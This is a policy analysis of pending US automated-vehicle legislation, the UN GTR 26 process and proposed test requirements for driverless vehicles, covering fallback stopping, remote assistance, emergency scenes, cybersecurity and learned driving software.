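The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) is a five-year, $580 billion transport bill with a section on automated lorries and buses in interstate commerce. The title *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) overstates the bill's progress. Only the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee had passed it, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May.

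The two bills use safety cases differently:

| | SELF DRIVE Act | BUILD America 250 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | All vehicles with an ADS | Commercial vehicles in interstate commerce |
| Safety threshold | No unreasonable risk | At least as safe as a human-driven vehicle |
| Deadline for the standard | 30 September 2027 | Two years |
| State law | New limits on state rules | Existing federal limits on state truck-safety law also cover automated trucks |

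The truck bill's wording is more demanding because a manufacturer would have to demonstrate that its vehicle met the threshold. How strict this requirement was in practice would depend largely on whom the manufacturer had to convince and which human drivers the department chose for the comparison.

The bill would also regulate the people who operate or monitor automated vehicles. According to Peters and colleagues, a human operator would have to be on board any vehicle carrying certain hazardous materials or mainly children, and a Level 3 truck would need a driver in the driver's seat. Remote drivers would have to hold suitable licences and work in the United States, and their monitoring time would count towards the legal limit on driving hours. A committee of industry, labour, police, safety groups and others would recommend further rules, including how many vehicles one remote worker may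 be responsible for.

Objectivity may be less of an obstacle for trucks. The Transportation Department regulates trucking companies under a separate law that does not require objective terms in the same way, and it already audits them and rates their safety. If Congress placed the new standard under that law, officials would have more room to judge a safety case. If the standard were an FMVSS, Congress would need to make clear that the objectivity requirement did not apply.

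### What happened to the bills in Congress?

Neither bill had become law by 5 December 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act falls under the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles car safety. By June, the parties on the committee had not agreed on the Act, and the committee had approved another vehicle-safety bill with no major provisions on automated driving. Peters and colleagues report that the committee's leaders still hoped to include the SELF DRIVE Act in the final transport package.

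Congress did not complete that package before the existing transport law expired on 30 September. Instead, it passed a short extension that runs until 11 December. The Senate approved the extension by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026), an update from the public transport association APTA. President Trump signed it on 2 September (Jeans-Gail, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*, 2026).

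In the November elections, Democrats won control of the House from January 2027. The week of the elections, Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had never debated or voted on the truck bill and was unlikely to do so in the time left. His organisation, Transportation for America, wants Congress to abandon the bill.

Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the House transport committee, plans to use the bill as a starting point. He said his colleagues lacked the time to begin from scratch, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026).

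Wood (2026) reports in *Division J Coalition Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding* that neither a further extension nor a long-term law was in place on 2 December. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the responsible Senate committees, wants to extend the current programmes through September 2027, according to Planetizen's *To extend surface transit funding, senate leader suggests government bailout* (2026). An extension would give the new Congress time to write a long-term law, but would not by itself create a standard for automated driving.

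Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members will then have to reintroduce them. The truck provisions seem more likely to survive because they had strong support from both parties in committee. The SELF DRIVE Act would need more support, and it would also need new dates because its deadline for the data repository passed on 30 September.

### What does the US vote for GTR 26 require?

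The United States does not have to adopt GTR 26, but its vote in June means that, under the 1998 Agreement, it must put the text through its domestic rulemaking process, try to reach a decision quickly, and give the UN written reasons if it decides against adoption. If it has not decided within a year, it must report on its progress every year until it does. The first report would be due in summer 2027.

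These duties put little pressure on a slow regulator. In 2008, WP.29 adopted a regulation on protecting pedestrians in car crashes, but NHTSA did not propose a corresponding US standard until 2024.

NHTSA could also adopt only part of GTR 26. A requirement to record when the system was driving would be fairly easy to state objectively, but requiring an assessor's approval of the safety case would face the same legal problem, because GTR 26 does not change the Vehicle Safety Act.

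OICA, which represents carmakers, and AAMVA, which represents state vehicle administrators, have both supported the general approach. Their support does not settle who would assess a safety case in a country without type approval, or whether states would have to give up their own permits.

### Who should judge the safety case, and should it be public?

Manufacturers have good reasons to prefer judging their own safety cases. They understand their systems best, and they already certify everything else on the car. Waiting for an official to read thousands of pages could also delay a software update that corrects a fault.

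Engineers who miss a hazard when designing the system are likely to miss it again when writing the safety case, so independent review is valuable even if reviewers sometimes disagree. If NHTSA cannot make a reviewer's approval a condition of sale, Congress could still require manufacturers to obtain an outside review and give the report to the agency. NHTSA would then know about any disagreement before a crash, without having to approve every vehicle.

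The SELF DRIVE Act would not require manufacturers to publish their safety cases. Manufacturers can reasonably object to releasing sensor designs or security weaknesses, but safety advocates have reason to distrust broad claims of confidentiality. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety has complained about excessive redactions in crash reports, and Tesla's public answer to the Cybercab audit was a single sentence.

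A public summary would be a reasonable compromise if the law specified its contents. Developers' voluntary safety assessments show how little a company may reveal when it chooses what to disclose. A useful summary would include the ODD, the main safety claims, the pass criteria and the results. Outside engineers could then question a weak criterion without seeing the source code.

### Should federal law displace state rules first?

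Once an FMVSS covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, the Vehicle Safety Act lets a state keep its own standard for that aspect only if it is identical to the federal one. No FMVSS covers how an ADS drives, so this rule does not yet prevent states from setting their own conditions.

The SELF DRIVE Act would limit the states much earlier. A state could not ban the sale of an ADS "in whole or in part" if the manufacturer had developed a safety case. It also could not require manufacturers to report crashes covered by the federal repository, although state agencies would have access to the federal data. States would keep control of traffic law, registration, vehicle inspections, insurance and congestion.

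The bill does not settle what would happen to a permit like California's. A robotaxi company could argue that a permit restricting where its vehicles drive is a partial ban. California could reply that the bill protects the sale of vehicles, not the right to operate them on every road. The state's November order keeping Waymo off freeways might therefore survive, but probably only after a lawsuit.

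People injured by an automated vehicle could also face uncertainty about which claims courts would allow. The bill preserves liability "at common law", so following the federal rules would not automatically protect a company from a lawsuit. The Vehicle Safety Act contains similar wording, but in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000), the Supreme Court still blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the claim conflicted with a federal standard that deliberately gave manufacturers a choice of restraints.

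Supporters of a single federal rule argue that differing state laws make it harder to run a national service. The Office of Management and Budget calls the current rules a "patchwork", and its agenda lists NHTSA's planned driving assessment as deregulatory. A company would benefit from proving once that its vehicle stops for school buses, instead of proving it again for every state.

Wilson reports that transport reform groups criticise the BUILD America 250 Act for clearing the way for "untested AVs". The criticism applies better to the SELF DRIVE Act, which would restrict state rules in exchange for a document that no outsider would have to examine. The truck bill at least requires a demonstration of safety, although federal law already limits how states can regulate truck safety.

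The case for overriding state driving requirements is weak while no federal test exists, because a state permit may be the only outside check before a service starts. The case becomes stronger as NHTSA adopts tests, and existing law would allow them to override state requirements one subject at a time. If NHTSA adopted a school-bus test, California could no longer impose a different one on manufacturers, but it could still restrict a company whose vehicles kept driving into roadworks.

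## What would a standard for fully driverless vehicles need to specify?

A US rule would have to specify what a vehicle must do when nobody aboard can drive it, whether the rule uses behaviour tests, a compulsory safety case or both. The EU's Level 4 regulation and the 2026 UN texts cover much of this in general terms but leave practical questions open. The figures in the tests suggested for each item are examples, and a regulator would need data before setting them.

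### Leaving the ODD

A standard should make manufacturers state each limit of a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) as something that the vehicle or its operator can measure. "No heavy rain" is too vague, but an inspector can check "no more than 10 mm of rain an hour". ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides common terms for roads, weather and traffic. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, doubts that regulators need to add to it. The Alliance argues that manufacturers already have a reason to be precise, because a loosely defined ODD gives them more to validate.

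That argument addresses how to describe a limit, but not how a vehicle would detect it. Waymo's vehicles sometimes slowed for flooded roads without stopping, and a limit on water depth doesn't help if the vehicle cannot measure depth. For each limit, the standard should require either a way for the vehicle to detect it or an outside control, such as an operator who withdraws the fleet after a flood warning. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond* lists a consistent description of ODDs as work the UN experts still have to do. The Alliance also wants to know how a manufacturer would change an ODD after certification.

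To test this, an inspector could drive the vehicle into artificial rain and increase the rain past the declared limit. The vehicle would have to begin its fallback within five seconds and accept no new trips until the rain eased.

### Traffic law that changes from place to place

A driverless vehicle needs the right traffic rules for each place, and the date on which any change takes effect. For example, drivers may usually turn right at a red light in California but generally not in New York City. The draft GTR required an ADS to comply with traffic rules within its "area of operation", but the UK noted in October that this term is undefined, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

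The Alliance for Automotive Innovation accepts this as a design goal but not as a federal standard, because states and cities write traffic laws that often require judgement. AAMVA wants manufacturers to document how their systems handle local differences and to update the software when rules change. It also wants local authorities to be able to tell operators about temporary restrictions.

A federal test could satisfy both without including every state's traffic code. An inspector could give the system two sets of rules, mark a boundary between them on a test track, and check that the vehicle turns on red only on the side where the rules allow it. NHTSA would test whether the system can apply a rule, while the states would still write and enforce the rules. The standard would also need to specify when a vehicle may break a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down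 van.

### Where should the vehicle stop?

Stopping in the lane can be more dangerous than driving on. Suppose a robotaxi loses one rear sensor just after a motorway bend, where following drivers can see only 100 metres ahead. If it stops in its lane, a driver travelling at 110 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² would hit it, because they need about 124 metres to stop. If the robotaxi continues at 60 km/h, the same driver needs a gap of only about 37 metres to slow to its speed.

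A vehicle that stops in its lane may also be in the way for much longer than one that drives on to a lay-by. In a lane carrying 1,000 vehicles an hour, more than 330 will come up behind a robotaxi that waits 20 minutes for recovery. About six will catch up with it if it drives 800 metres to a lay-by at 60 km/h.

Whether a robotaxi should pull over or stay still depends on the problem, such as having lost its forward view or having a person underneath it. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian because it pulled over when it should have stayed still. A standard therefore has to specify where a vehicle should stop based on why it is stopping.

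According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN texts specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or where it should stop. In September, Canada proposed listing possible resting positions, such as the lane, the shoulder or a parking spot. It also wanted the automated driving system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach one, which would make it harder to justify simply braking in the lane.

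For the October meeting, the UK also asked how to define a mitigated risk condition and assess its risk, whether the feature should switch off afterwards, and what duties remain once the vehicle has stopped, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. An ADS that switches off cannot move the vehicle when a fire engine needs the lane, but one that stays on might drive away while a paramedic is leaning through the door. The UK also noted that the texts have no provision for reactivating a system after a fault clears, such as when rain washes mud off a sensor.

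After a collision, the draft GTR would require the vehicle to stay still unless a "road safety agent", such as a police officer, directs it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that help may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. On a level crossing, waiting for an officer after a minor collision could kill the passengers. The rule needs an exception for immediate danger, but the vehicle should still check that nobody is underneath or trapped against it before moving.

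The reporting rules may also continue to leave out stops in unsafe places. A July proposal for the UN guidance would treat a stop as a failure if the vehicle does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. It also removed the text about the chosen stopping place. A manufacturer whose safety case allows stops on tram tracks might not have to report such a stop.

A standard could prohibit stopping on level crossings, tram tracks and fire-station exits if the vehicle can still move safely. On a test track, an inspector could disable a rear sensor while the vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h with a clear lay-by 500 metres ahead, and the vehicle would have to reach the lay-by. In another run, the inspector would disable the forward sensors, and the vehicle would have to stop within a set distance. After each stop, it would have to turn on its hazard lamps and connect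 the passengers to a staff member within 30 seconds.

### Who may help from outside?

The UN text mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. In October the UK sorted the terms into four categories, which differ most when the connection fails:

| Category | What the person outside does | If the connection drops |
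|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated feature until someone lifts the order | The order may never arrive |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles without driving them | The vehicle drives on unobserved |
| Remote assistance | Gives information while the ADS keeps driving | The ADS must decide alone or wait |
| Remote driving | Performs the dynamic driving task | Nobody is driving until a backup takes over |

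The EU's Level 4 rules make the same distinction between assistance and driving, and BSI (2023) excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. In Britain, the Law Commission (2023) dealt with remote driving separately and saw a need to license the companies that do it. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* explains that one person may do several of these jobs. A standard therefore has to regulate the task rather than the job title.

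Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a delivery van and proposes crossing the centre line to pass it. A remote assistant sees an empty road on the cameras and approves, and then the connection drops. Six seconds later, as the robotaxi is about to pull out, a car approaches from the other direction. The ADS has to check the road itself and treat the approval only as permission to cross the line. The approval should also expire after a few seconds. If the vehicle cannot finish the manoeuvre, it can wait behind the van.

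A remotely driven vehicle has no such margin. If it loses its connection at 30 km/h, it travels about 4 metres in the half-second it might need to detect the loss, then nearly 9 metres while braking at 4 m/s². Unless an ADS takes over, nobody is watching the road while the vehicle covers those 13 metres.

Remote termination does not work on a vehicle that has lost its connection, because the vehicle cannot receive the order to stop. The operator could make each vehicle renew its permission to drive every few minutes and pull over if renewal fails. But a network failure would then stop the whole fleet at once, perhaps during the earthquake or fire that caused the failure.

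Remote staff can be overwhelmed even when every connection works. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds. On average, about four assistants are busy. If a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and each vehicle asks every ten minutes, 50 assistants would be busy. A team of ten could answer only 1,200 of the 6,000 requests an hour. Something similar happened during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, when Waymo vehicles stopped at junctions where the lights were out and the company attributed some delays to a surge in requests.

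The UK suggests defining terms first, without adding duties, and possibly developing requirements later for what an ADS must do when expected support does not arrive. Agreeing on the terms first is sensible, but the later requirements matter more for safety. An inspector could test compliance by cutting the connection at random moments during 50 assisted manoeuvres. The vehicle would have to avoid a collision every time, never stop in the middle of a junction, and never act on an approval more than five seconds old. The operator would also have to show that it could handle ten times the usual number of requests.

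### Emergency scenes and roadworks

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. The letter, NHTSA (2026), describes vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called the problem a functional insufficiency and rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases". Functional insufficiency is an engineering term for when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate.

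Waymo needed separate recalls for vehicles that drove into closed freeway lanes and for vehicles that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. A vehicle could respond correctly to traffic cones and still misread an officer's hand signals. A standard therefore needs separate tests for recognising a scene, obeying people who direct traffic, clearing a path and letting emergency crews take charge of the vehicle.

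A robotaxi has little time to get remote help when it must clear a path for an emergency vehicle. If a stationary robotaxi first detects an ambulance approaching from 150 metres behind at 80 km/h, the robotaxi has less than seven seconds to move. A remote assistant who takes 30 seconds to answer would be too late, so the ADS must be able to make way on its own.

The EU's tests already include police signals and roadworks, while the UN experts have left "priority vehicles and road safety agents" for their second phase of work. Japan proposes a lamp at the front and rear to show when an ADS is driving. An officer could see from it whether to signal to the vehicle or to a person inside. About 70 percent of respondents in surveys in Japan, the UK, the US and Germany supported some outward sign that an ADS is driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

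It is less clear whose gestures a vehicle should obey. A police officer, a roadworker and a passer-by in a yellow jacket may all wave at it. A prankster can send a vehicle that obeys everyone into a closed road, but a vehicle that obeys only people in uniform may ignore someone warning of a collapsed bridge. A reasonable rule would require the vehicle to stop for anyone who signals clearly, but to have stronger evidence of the person's authority before it passes a red light or enters a closed lane.

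Inspectors can stage these situations the same way each time. An inspector could place a fire engine across two lanes at night, with a hose on the road and some of the cones knocked over, and the vehicle would have to stop before the hose. A dummy with moving arms could then direct it past a red light. Specifying the dummy's clothing, gestures and lighting would help make the test objective, as the law requires.

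### Passengers with no driver

Besides driving, a taxi driver checks that everyone is aboard, helps to secure a wheelchair and notices if a passenger collapses. The UN experts have left such tasks for their second phase, and NHTSA is considering guidance on accessible design. NACTO has asked NHTSA to support accessible services in cities.

A standard should specify how a blind passenger finds the right vehicle and learns why it has stopped, how a deaf passenger communicates with remote staff, and how a wheelchair user gets out if the power fails. Regulators also have to decide whether every vehicle must accommodate wheelchair users or only part of each fleet. Adapting part of a fleet costs less, but wheelchair users may then wait longer than other passengers.

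Disabled people should take part in the test. Each participant would have to board, ask the vehicle to stop, contact staff and get out, all without another passenger's help. Inspectors could have participants repeat the exit with the main power off, and check whether someone in a wheelchair can reach the emergency controls.

### Sensor and computing failures

A standard for driverless vehicles could require the manufacturer to list the parts that must work and what the vehicle may still do without the others. Airlines use a similar document, the minimum equipment list, to decide whether an aircraft may fly with a broken part. For example, a robotaxi might be allowed to finish its trip at 40 km/h if a side camera failed, but have to stop at once if a forward sensor failed.

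The EU already requires testers to simulate faults, but a list of single failures can miss a shared cause, such as the failure of a power supply that feeds two computers. An inspector could disconnect each sensor, computer and shared supply in turn and compare the vehicle's response with the list. Another test could gradually cover a camera with dirt, because a system may detect a dead camera at once but miss a slow decline in image quality. The standard would also have to specify whether a vehicle may restart by itself after a fault clears or needs an inspection first.

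### Cybersecurity

UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing cyber risks and to assess the risks of each vehicle type. No FMVSS covers cybersecurity. Driverless fleets need extra attention because an attacker who breaches a remote support centre could send the same false instruction to thousands of vehicles. Remote termination is useful after such an attack, but attackers also have a strong incentive to target it.

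The standard should require the automated driving system to reject an unsafe instruction, whoever sends it. Testers could log in with a remote assistant's credentials and instruct the vehicle to enter a blocked lane. They could also send false satellite signals that shift the vehicle's apparent position by 50 metres, and check that it detects that this position conflicts with its camera data and map. Passing would show only that the vehicle resisted these particular attacks, so regulators would have to decide how often manufacturers should repeat the tests with new attacks.

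### Learned software

Japan sees advantages in end-to-end systems, which use a single AI model for the whole driving task. They can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. In October, Japan raised concerns about visibility, reproducibility and finding the causes of accidents.

An assessor may be unable to see how the model reached a decision. An end-to-end model may not produce a list of the objects it has detected. A developer can train it to display one, but the assessor could not tell from the list whether the model used it to decide when to brake.

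A standard should distinguish between reproducing a vehicle's calculations and reproducing its behaviour on the road. A company can usually repeat a calculation exactly if it has stored the sensor data, the software version and any random settings. Behaviour on the road is harder to reproduce because the light and the positions of other vehicles are never quite the same. If a vehicle stops for a pedestrian in 19 of 20 nearly identical runs, its developer may be able to replay the failure exactly without knowing how often it will happen in traffic.

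Replaying a recording also helps investigators find causes. Suppose a robotaxi hits a lorry with a picture of an open road painted on its back. Investigators can replay the recording through the model, then edit out the picture and replay it again. If the model now brakes, the picture probably contributed. Investigators don't need to understand the network's internal calculations to do this, but they can only confirm causes they think to test.

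Japan has proposed identifying the issues, discussing whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements, and only then drafting amendments. The Netherlands prefers an AI management system alongside manufacturers' existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. If a vehicle failed to detect a cyclist, an auditor could trace which data the model was trained on, which tests it had passed and who had approved its release. That would help find organisational causes, but would not make the model's decision any easier to understand. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a separate UN group on AI is due to discuss on 14 December whether its reference document should also cover human oversight and controllability.

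One reply to these concerns is that regulators can test outcomes whatever the design. AAMVA supports rules about what an ADS must achieve, without prescribing its algorithms. For example, a rule that requires a vehicle to stop before hitting a child will not become outdated when developers change their methods.

This is a good reason not to ban end-to-end systems, but it doesn't solve the problem. Assessors use their knowledge of a design to judge situations they have not tested. If a separate rule limits the vehicle to 30 km/h near schools, an assessor can read the rule and test it at a few schools. If the model has instead learned from examples to slow down, the assessor needs to test it at many more schools, with different signs, fences and lighting. End-to-end systems should meet the same safety threshold, but they may need more tests to show that they do.

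Retraining needs particular care because a model that does better on average can still have a new fault. Suppose the old model passes 970 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 985. The new model's 15 failures may include a stopped school bus that the old one always handled. A standard could require every version to pass a set of scenarios, some of them secret so that developers cannot train for them. It could also require the manufacturer to reproduce the model's recorded decisions after a crash.

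### When must a service stop?

Before a service starts, the company and the regulator should agree which events will suspend it, how much of the fleet each suspension will cover, and what evidence would allow service to resume. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October the European Commission proposed emergency recovery plans for fleet-wide failures and a clearer split of duties between manufacturers and operators. AAMVA suggests graduated responses, from notifying the manufacturer to temporarily restricting operation. Neither proposal sets a numerical threshold for suspension.

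Waymo's closed-lane incidents show the effect a numerical limit could have. If a rule had required the company to suspend freeway service after the second incursion following a completed repair, Waymo would have had to do so well before California's order of 11 November. Immediate compliance would have prevented nine of the 11 autumn incidents.

A trigger based on a fixed count suits serious failures that should almost never happen. For ordinary crashes, a rate per mile is fairer, because a large fleet will have more crashes than a small one even if it is safer. A company could avoid either trigger by not reporting incidents, so regulators should also count reports from police, schools and road crews. Before the service opens, an inspector could run a drill that requires the operator to stop every vehicle in a chosen area within a set time, without leaving any on a level crossing.

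### What voluntary standards add

Developers can already use three voluntary standards that cover much of this ground:

- **UL 4600**, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and calls for measurements in service that show whether an assumption was wrong.
- **ISO 34502**, from 2022, gives engineers a process for finding and testing critical scenarios. These may come from perception problems such as glare, from other traffic, or from difficulties in controlling the vehicle.
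- **ISO/TS 5083**, from 2025, covers the development of Level 3 and Level 4 systems, from safety goals and design through to validation and monitoring on the road.

A company could follow all three standards and still produce an unsafe vehicle. Suppose it collects its scenarios in a city without trams, tests its vehicles thoroughly against them, and has an independent assessor review the safety case. If it then expands to a city with trams, its vehicles may stop on the tracks because nobody included that hazard. The standards would help a careful team notice the omission, but they do not set a pass mark for a particular vehicle or guarantee that the evidence for its safety is good enough.

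Voluntary standards could still save regulators work. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggests that NHTSA might use them in an assessment that other countries could later recognise. The assessment would be more convincing if NHTSA added its own tests for hazards such as emergency scenes.

### What NHTSA and the UN plan to cover

NHTSA plans to publish voluntary guidance in chapters and then combine them, according to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. The UN experts have their own list for the second phase of work on Regulation 185 and GTR 26:

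| Subject | NHTSA's possible chapters | UN second-phase list |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency crews | Emergency responder interactions | Priority vehicles and road safety agents |
| Roadworks | Work zone operations | No separate item |
| Stopping | Post-crash behaviour | Mitigated risk conditions |
| Remote support | Remote assistance and oversight | Remote assistance and connectivity |
| Local traffic law | Laws of multiple jurisdictions | No separate item |
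| Passengers | Accessible design | Tasks other than driving |
| Learned software | No separate chapter | End-to-end AI |

NHTSA's list follows recent American incidents more closely, while the UN list includes more issues that the UN's own texts left unresolved. The results of the UN work could also become binding in countries that apply Regulation 185, but NHTSA's guidance will not be binding. NHTSA is working on performance requirements separately. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia to support a national standard.

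### Could the driving system have its own approval?

The separate approval that the UK considered in October would treat an ADS as a "separate technical unit", like a tyre or a lamp. The supplier would be responsible for the unit, and the carmaker for fitting it correctly.

Fitting a tyre correctly depends on a short list of conditions, such as its size and load, but an ADS depends on the vehicle in many more ways. Suppose an authority approves a system in a car that brakes at 7 m/s², and a carmaker fits it to a van that manages only 5.5 m/s². From 50 km/h, the van needs nearly 4 metres more to stop. Its cameras may also sit higher and miss a small child close to the front. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales preferred that approval cover the automated vehicle, not the ADS by itself.

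The UK's October paper leaves room for a compromise in which shared requirements cover the safety management system and each vehicle has its own validation. An authority could audit the supplier once and approve the system for stated sensor positions, braking performance and computer hardware. The carmaker would then show that its vehicle stays within those limits and repeat the tests that depend on them, such as emergency braking and detecting pedestrians close to the vehicle. This would avoid much of the repeated paperwork.

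The approval would also have to name the company responsible for each kind of fault. If a robotaxi brakes late, the software supplier may blame the brakes and the carmaker may blame the software. Both should have to give investigators their records, and one of them should have to start a recall without waiting to settle who pays.
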